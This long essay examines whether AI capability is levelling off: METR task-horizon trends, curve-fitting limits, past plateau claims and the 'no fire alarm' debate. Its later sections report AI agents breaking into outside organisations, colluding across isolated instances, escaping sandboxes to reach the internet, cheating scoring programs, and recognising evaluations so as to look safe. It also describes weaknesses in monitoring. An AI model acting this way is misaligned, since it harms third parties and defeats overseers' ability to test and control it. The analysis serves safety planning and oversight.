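Grace argued that general AI might cross the human range much faster than chess programs did if it worked more like a brain. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. She made a very rough estimate, based on the correlation between human brain size and intelligence, that doubling the size of a brain would add about 300 points.

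She also observed that Go programs were not yet superhuman but were getting close. Fourteen months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Go programs went from never having won a professional game to this victory in only six months. Decades of gradual progress in Go gave little warning of what a new method would do in the same game, and general ability is much harder to predict.

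The choice of fields also biases the evidence about ceilings. A reader of the Slate Star Codex essay pointed out that people compare humans with machines only where both have a chance of winning, so there are no contests in compiling spreadsheets. Similarly, ceilings are easiest to find in fields where the rules are fixed and the best possible result is known. AI should level off in such fields whether or not its general ability has a low ceiling.

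### How far a narrow plateau should change the probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how little a plateau in chess reveals. Suppose a planner gives the low-ceiling world a probability of 0.60, as in the worked example. Chess engines would almost certainly level off in that world, so let the probability of a plateau there be 0.95. They would probably level off in the high-ceiling world as well, because chess has a best possible way to play however capable AI becomes, so let the probability there be 0.90. After seeing a plateau, the planner's probability of a low ceiling is

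(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 0.61

The plateau is only 1.06 times as likely in one world as in the other. However striking the plateau looks, this likelihood ratio determines how much it should change the planner's beliefs.

In the worked example with the original harms, the planner should stop building the safeguard only if the probability of a low ceiling rises above 5/7, or about 71%. Raising it that far from 60% would take ten independent results as strong as the chess plateau. Plateaus in chess, Go and Hex are not independent, because all three games have a perfect way to play. If the harms are ten times as large, the probability would have to exceed 97%, which requires evidence about 23 times as likely if the ceiling is low as if it is high.

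A narrow result is more informative if it would be surprising in only one of the two worlds. The table gives examples, with probabilities chosen only for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if the ceiling is low | Probability if the ceiling is high | New probability of a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines level off | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Chess engines never level off | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
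| AI stalls just above the best experts in several open-ended fields | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| AI pulls far ahead of experts in an open-ended field, given the same time and information | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

An open-ended field here is one where nobody knows the best possible result, such as scientific research or military strategy. A stall in such a field would be persuasive evidence of a general limit on AI ability only if neither the method nor the measure explained it. Human experts would also need to be far from any limit set by chance or missing information. Otherwise, AI would level off near the experts' level whether or not its general ability was limited.

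Limiting AI to human speed, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would make either result easier to interpret. If AI could only tie with experts at that speed in field after field, that would suggest a low ceiling on the quality of its judgement. Such ties would be much weaker evidence for a planner worried about AI's total power, including its speed and numbers.

The 0.15 in the table may be too low, since researchers can easily mistake the limit of a method for a ceiling. Forecasters made this mistake with the 10³⁰ years of weather records, and the persuasion ceiling reported in June 2024 lasted only until the conversation experiments of July 2025. If allowing for such mistakes raises that probability to 0.40, a reported stall in several open-ended fields raises the planner's estimate only from 0.60 to 0.69, just short of the 0.71 needed to stop building.

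## Reading a plateau from task-length trends and benchmarks

If AI ability in general began to level off, many people would look for the evidence in the chart from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research nonprofit, produces the chart, which shows how long a task each leading model can complete. The line has climbed steeply since 2019. It should bend near a ceiling, but spotting the bend early and working out where the ceiling lies is difficult, partly because METR keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough and partly because of the shape of the curve.

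### How METR measures a task horizon

A model's *task horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's 2026 task set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt.

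METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. It then runs a model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, α represents the model's ability, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which *p* = 1/2, so log₂ *t* = α/β.

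A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code.

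Most of the horizons below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last figure comes from a press report of METR's November update in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

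| Model | Date | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

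The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. With a larger task set, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. The November reports give a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold rise each year.

### Where the tasks run out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and the latter have become scarce. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and since May 2026 METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, even the narrower interval covers about 11 months of progress. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed that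 the noise is extreme.

With so few long tasks, small scoring decisions strongly affect the results. Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them. Six runs on each of the five longest tasks make 30 attempts. If a model passed all six runs of one task by cheating, counting those runs as failures would lower its success rate on the five tasks by 20 percentage points.

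The task lengths are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its enlarged set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the lengths across all 228 tasks come from an expert instead of an average of several people's times.

Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether equal jumps in the horizon mean equal progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from data on 26 AI systems instead of assuming it. Their result was close to METR's assumption except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

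No one knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take several weeks. If it rises steeply, METR's line will flatten even if AI ability keeps improving at the same rate. A modest improvement in ability will make the line rise sharply if difficulty hardly increases with length. So far, measuring ability in hours has not distorted the trend much. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, and rescaled the result, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly.

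*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks, without which METR could not have measured GPT-6 Astra. METR estimated how long these tasks would take people, so the top of the chart now depends more on such estimates.

### Why early data cannot reveal the top of an S-curve

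Even perfect measurements would not reveal a distant ceiling. The usual model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR uses to relate success to task length. For a horizon *H* that grows over time *t*, it is

*H*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

*K* is the ceiling, *m* is the midpoint (the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling), and *r* is the early growth rate. The early doubling time is 0.69/*r*.

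Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula becomes

*H*(*t*) ≈ *K*e^(−*rm*) × e^(*rt*)

This is ordinary exponential growth. The early data determine *r* and the combination *K*e^(−*rm*), but not the ceiling *K* or the midpoint *m* separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives the same early curve. With a doubling time of four months, a curve with a ceiling ten times as high and a midpoint about 13 months later fits the early data equally well.

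The curve starts to bend before the midpoint. Its growth rate is *r*(1 − *H*/*K*), so the doubling time lengthens as the horizon *H* rises toward the ceiling *K*. The table shows this for a curve that begins with a doubling time of four months.

| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Current doubling time | Time until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.04 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
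| 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 33% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 0 |

When the horizon is at 10% of the ceiling, the midpoint is only 13 months away, but the doubling time has lengthened by less than two weeks. The horizon is just 10% lower than if growth had stayed exponential, so a model measured at 16 hours would otherwise have reached about 18. That two-hour difference is much smaller than METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which is more than 46 hours wide for a published value of "at least 16 hours".

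An observer would miss a large difference between possible ceilings. If 16 hours is 10% of the ceiling, AI will level off at tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work. If it is 1%, the ceiling is 1,600 hours, most of a working year. To determine which ceiling applies from the current growth rate, the observer has to distinguish a doubling time of 4.4 months from one of 4.04 months.

Published estimates of the recent doubling time already differ by more than that, from 89 days in January 2026 to about 3.6 months in November. Suppose the true doubling time were four months and an observer had two measurements a year apart, with independent errors and each as uncertain as the one for Claude Mythos Preview. The plausible range for the doubling time would run from about two and a half months to eleven. Measuring many models narrows this range, and errors in the lengths of shared tasks partly cancel.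 But the observer also has to detect the change in the growth rate within about a year, when only a few new models set records.

It would be easier to notice if the doubling time had slowed to six months. But by then the midpoint would be only four months away, and the horizon could at most triple before it stopped growing.

### Attempts to fit a flattening curve

METR tried other curves before choosing an exponential one. For models released up to March 2025, a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted much worse. METR rejects the logistic curve because, with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

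Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to results from the 15 models that had set records on METR's first task set. The last of these was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. The best-fitting curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, so on that curve growth had already begun to slow. They concluded that an early plateau was as well supported as continued exponential growth.

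A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours on that task set, so the fitted ceiling must have been roughly four hours. In December, METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, to its chart with a horizon of about five hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The interval for that estimate is wide, but even its lower bound of 5 hours is above the fitted ceiling.

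The fit went wrong partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 20-minute miss on one of the newest models counts for more than a tenfold error on GPT-3.5. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. On the scale Ge and colleagues used, the logistic curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the logistic curve has one more adjustable parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had fitted. They acknowledge both problems and present the result as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

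Their second model, unlike the first, gives a reason to expect a plateau. It treats AI ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own S-curve, so when one levels off, the other can keep total growth looking exponential for a while. They estimate that basic models passed the midpoint of their curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

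Ge and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified version of the model, in which growth slows each time a technology levels off. If two technologies start out growing at the same rate, total growth halves when the first levels off. METR's figures since 2024 show faster growth instead, with doubling times shorter than the seven months of the earlier trend. Reports from November 2026 still put the doubling time at 3.6 months, about four months after the forecast began to flatten. That is a short test, but it doesn't favour the model. The evidence is still consistent with the broader idea that each method runs out and progress depends on finding the next, because a new method could have arrived in time without outsiders being able to tell when.

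The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* bases a milder forecast on computing costs. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Spending on it can grow faster than a company's whole computing budget only while its share of that budget is small. The post predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share becomes sizable. The reported doubling time does not yet show this slowdown, but the forecast period has another year left.

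Such a slowdown could easily be mistaken for an approaching ceiling. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, the horizon would still be growing exponentially at its old pace, but someone fitting a logistic curve would conclude that it had reached nearly half its ceiling and could only double once more.

### Saturated tests and saturated ability

Many benchmarks level off, usually because models have learned to pass them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers introduce a test, models soon get nearly everything right, and the researchers write a harder one whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. A high score also doesn't necessarily show that a model is broadly useful. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks.

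The same thing happened to METR's own tasks. METR released its enlarged set at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called that set "nearly saturated". Scores on those tasks alone would have shown a plateau, but the longer tasks added in November separated the newest models again. As with lopsided openings in chess, the new test showed that the plateau reflected the limits of the old tasks rather than those of the models.

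A smaller case comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measured the model without letting it write out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra got so many tasks right that the researchers could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The test was close to its limit while the ability it measured was years ahead of the forecast.

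One remedy is to combine many benchmarks, as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does by estimating their difficulty and the ability of many models on a common scale. As models master old benchmarks, their scores come to depend on harder ones, so the index has no built-in maximum. However, a point on the index has no plain meaning, unlike an hour of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rough conversion in which a five-point rise on the index has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He reports that the index has risen steadily for years. If his conversion holds, a plateau in ability should appear in the index even after METR's tasks become too easy to measure it, provided that the newer benchmarks are hard enough.

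Even with an index, it is hard to tell from a few noisy points whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the index, including scores for models the company had not released. The main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

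Others have read the same points differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart with several trend lines and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit well. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If observers can't agree whether the growth rate nearly doubled, they have little chance of detecting the 10% slowdown that a logistic curve shows when it is a tenth of the way to its ceiling.

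METR and Naam also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If that analysis is right, a fall in investment could flatten the index even if AI capability had not reached a limit.

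### Work that benchmarks leave out

AI progress could also plateau on kinds of work that nobody has been measuring. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such tasks differ so much from real work that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The tasks involve no other people, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of anyone's job. They are weaker objections to the trend, because the tasks have been artificial in the same ways throughout.

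METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Ord's argument about tasks whose answers no computer can check implies that progress on tasks like these would stall. But a single round of results can't show whether models that score poorly today are stuck or improving fast.

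Naam thinks the trend in real work is already much slower than the benchmarks imply. Using internal data from Google and OpenAI on how often AI completes their own research tasks, he estimates the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He puts it at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than an extrapolation from benchmark scores. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than in METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, published in 2025, AI would by now be completing tasks several months long.

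OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a different pattern for longer tasks. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

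Both findings can be true. An agent may become much better at hard tasks while still failing one short task in four because of an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool. Naam's figure includes a rough adjustment for such failures. Success also varies widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A planner looking for a ceiling should therefore follow several success rates and several kinds of work. The large gap between benchmarks and real work is weak evidence of a ceiling, because it may only mean that AI has further to go. A gap that kept widening for years would be better evidence.

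### The record of plateau claims

Some past claims of a plateau are now old enough to check. Ge and colleagues recall that, before reasoning models arrived in late 2024, many researchers thought capabilities were levelling off because larger training runs had become prohibitively expensive. The table adds their own two fitted curves, the computing-cost forecast and the persuasion ceiling of June 2024.

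| Claim | Evidence for it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability is levelling off (2024) | Rising cost of larger training runs | The 50% horizon went from 40 minutes to about 5 hours in the year after o1 |
| AI persuasion is near its ceiling (June 2024) | Larger models barely more persuasive | Conversation and special training raised it within 13 months |
| Growth passed its midpoint in June 2025 (February 2026) | Logistic curve fitted to 15 models | A horizon of 12 hours within two weeks |
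| Growth flattens after July 2026 (February 2026) | Separate curves for basic models and reasoning | No slowing reported by November 2026 |
| Growth slows in 2026 or 2027 (early 2026) | Limits on computing budgets | No slowing reported by November 2026 |

The first three claims have failed, at least as predictions about AI as a whole, though each had some truth in it. Ge and colleagues still think that basic models levelled off in 2024, and larger models did yield diminishing returns in persuasion. In both cases, progress resumed because developers changed the method. The evidence for a plateau had depended on the method staying the same. The last two claims remain open.

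All three plateau claims failed, which is a poor record but a tiny sample. If each claim had an independent 60% chance of being right, all three would still fail about 6% of the time. The failures were not independent, since reasoning models disproved the first claim and helped disprove the third. People who collect such claims also remember the ones that failed most embarrassingly.

Forecasters who expected steady growth have also been wrong, in both directions. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that their forecasts for the end of 2026 already seemed "much too conservative" a month after they made them. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would be handling far longer tasks by now than it does.

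To know a signal's error rates, planners also need to know how often analysts would recognise a real plateau, and how late. The record can't show this because general AI ability has not yet reached one.

It does bear on how often people claim a plateau when there is none. The worked example at the end of the last section used 0.15 for the probability of a reported stall in a high-ceiling world, then raised it to 0.40 to allow for mistakes. People made at least three plateau claims in about two years of rapid growth, though none rested on a stall in several open-ended fields. If that justifies raising the figure to 0.50, a reported stall would raise the planner's probability of a low ceiling only from 0.60 to 0.64.

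## Whether clear evidence arrives before the point of no return

People may need years to work out whether AI capability is levelling off, and they may not have that long. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence becomes clear while starting a safeguard would still help.

The wait for clear evidence, *S* in the earlier formula, is longer than the time until a sign of danger first appears. Someone also has to notice the sign and understand it, and then the people needed to put the safeguard in place have to agree on what it means. A company can pause its own training once its managers agree, but an international verification system needs the agreement of many governments. Work on the safeguard that takes longest to build therefore also has to wait longest to start.

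Kokotajlo warns that the point of no return could come years before the milestones people usually watch for, such as the world economy doubling within four years. His examples also suggest that agreement gets harder as that point approaches. In one, AI has become too profitable to slow down, and people wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition. Someone who waits for better evidence in that situation may get it too late to persuade anyone with power.

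### The argument that there will be no alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no event will bring general agreement that AGI is close. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

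Yudkowsky thinks the students in groups had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expects AI to produce evidence like the smoke, but no shared signal like the alarm. Whenever AI does something impressive, critics can reply that the task must have been easier than people thought, and they are sometimes right. When the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it showed in part that a machine could win at chess without anything like general intelligence.

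Yudkowsky writes that if we had watched a thousand Earths go through the same history, we might know that a computer winning at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. We have watched only one. This makes it hard to calculate the value of waiting, because the calculation requires a signal's error rates, and we can't estimate those from a single history.

Experts close to the work can also be badly wrong. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing AI could not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far off, but only two answered. One prediction was that scores on a test of common-sense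 language understanding, then at 50% or 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%. A few months later a paper reported about 70%.

These stories show that experts can miss something very close, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that the two situations felt the same to the people in them.

A reader of the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If dangerous AI were equally likely to arrive in any year, waiting would never reveal that it was close. A planner could still work out how long to wait. Suppose that a safeguard started today would be ready in time, and that each year of waiting brings a 5% chance of missing the deadline. The chance of being late after *S* years is then

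*q* = 1 − 0.95^*S*

In the worked example, waiting for the imperfect signal is worthwhile only while *q* is below 0.275. That allows a wait of about six years if the yearly risk is 5%, or three years if it is 10%. If the harms are ten times as large, even perfect information is worth a wait of only about ten months at the 5% rate. So a planner can decide when to stop waiting without an alarm, but has to guess the yearly risk.

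### Escaping without an alarm

Grace (2021) doubts that people usually need an alarm, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. In her experience, people escalate their response to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look.

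She gives several cases in which people took precautions without one decisive event. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and countries began to ban them, but smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate. Biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them had raised concerns, and some colleagues opposed them until the end. Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce an immediate response that everyone could agree on, and Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

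These cases are good evidence that people can act while the signs are still open to dispute, but weaker evidence that they will act in time. The ozone layer thinned over decades, and the biologists could stop their own experiments. Grace herself says that the usual process of discussion "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

Her most useful observation is that people decided in advance how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and that everybody should leave when it rings. Whoever writes such a rule long before a fire can be cautious without looking frightened. People can also promise in advance to leave if the alarm sounds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point about fire drills, which train children to respond whether or not they can see a fire. If governments and companies agreed beforehand on what to do, they would not have to agree after the warning sign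 appeared. AI companies' danger thresholds are an attempt to settle the response in advance.

### Whether weaker systems will show the danger first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be no alarm. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects no strong consensus until AI poses a meaningful risk of permanent catastrophe each year. But he thinks people can learn a great deal before then. He argues that because developers train AI to do impressive things, other systems will have done something slightly less impressive before any system can overpower humanity with new technology. Weaker systems will also make mistakes that researchers can study, and will help with the research.

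Christiano, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts this view in measurable terms. He expects world output to double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would be impossible to miss. But the one-year doubling could begin immediately afterward. Anyone who had waited the full four years might then have about a year left before the economy doubled again, and on Kokotajlo's account the point of no return might already have passed. Reacting after the first year of 19% growth would leave more time, though probably too little for a verification system that takes six years to build.

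Christiano also gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which this warning would not come. That is above the 0.275 at which waiting for the imperfect signal stops being worthwhile. A planner who shares Christiano's odds and thinks a fast takeoff would make a late start useless should therefore build the safeguard now, even though they expect gradual progress. The calculation is less clear if a fast takeoff would come too soon even for a safeguard started today, because waiting would then lose nothing in a fast takeoff.

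Critics of the gradual view reply that weak systems may not show how strong ones will behave, because a system too weak to escape human control cannot show what it would do if it could escape. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity to escape, but they still need a theory of how the system's behaviour will change as it becomes more capable, and they cannot test that theory until the opportunity is real. Christiano answers that training continues as ability grows, so systems do not go from weak to strong in a single leap, and that researchers can study deception in systems too weak to do much harm.

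Christiano's argument seems stronger for abilities than for intentions. Training rewards an AI for displaying its abilities, which makes them hard to hide for long, but it gives the AI no similar reason to display a wish to escape. Christiano also accepts that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving the underlying safety problem, so researchers could get plenty of warning from weaker systems while companies kept deploying stronger ones.

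### What makes the warning shorter

Automated research would speed up AI progress but not treaty negotiations. If it produced more than three years' worth of progress in one year, as Davidson and Houlden think more likely than not, a warning sign that at today's pace would appear three years before the danger would instead appear less than a year before it.

Outsiders also see new systems late, because companies use them internally before releasing them. If a company uses a model for four months before release, and task horizons double every four months, the public evidence is always one doubling behind. Yudkowsky made the same point about physics, arguing that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and that most physicists could not have known about Fermi's reactor while he was building it. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after actions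 by models it had not released, so a rule that applied only at release would have applied too late. UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use.

Evidence is also delayed when tests reach their upper limit, because someone has to build harder ones. Nine months passed between METR's report that its task set was nearly saturated and its update with longer tasks. If time horizons were doubling every four months, they grew almost fivefold in that time.

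*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be the hardest problem to correct. In one experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, its rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers usually detect it from a model's written reasoning, so they can miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

To see how this weakens a test, suppose there is a 40% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use. The test catches 80% of dangerous models that do not recognise it and never flags a safe one. Suppose also, pessimistically, that a dangerous model always behaves well when it recognises the test. The table shows how much reassurance a clean result gives.

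| Tests the model recognises | Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 13% |
| 20.6% | 64% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% | 40% |

After a rise like the one at OpenAI, a planner who saw a clean result would face a 20% chance of danger instead of 13%. The result would be moderately weaker evidence of safety, but the planner might not know that. If the model recognised every test, a clean result would provide no evidence of safety, even though it would look the same as before.

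### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents took actions their developers had not authorised, some of which affected other organisations. The largest known case was in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

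ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions afterwards, including one about an Australian government website. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported in July. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

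| Incident or weakness | When it happened or evaluators found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| An OpenAI research model reached the internet | 20 September | By 25 September |
| METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | Earlier in 2026 | 22 October |

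Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The public learned of Anthropic's earliest incident at least three months after it happened. One weakness that METR and Redwood found could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

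OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit's count is an allegation, but it suggests that many small signs had appeared before outsiders could see a pattern.

Experts can have the relevant facts and still miss what they mean. While testing its defences after the September incident, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in their code in February, but nobody had realised it was a security problem, and they had not released a new version.

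### What the companies did and whether the pauses have ended

OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 18 August, five weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack and to preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources into safety. The company had stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

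After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI more widely paused the training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks an outsider could reasonably have thought the pause was still in force.

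Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

Anthropic's delay is the only one of these pauses still in effect in early December. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would put off the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News quotes him as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. He wants stronger safeguards before training starts, and will extend the delay if they are not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continue.

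Wider agreement came more slowly and was less strict. In late September, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of their safety controls. On 16 November, OpenAI signed contracts with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

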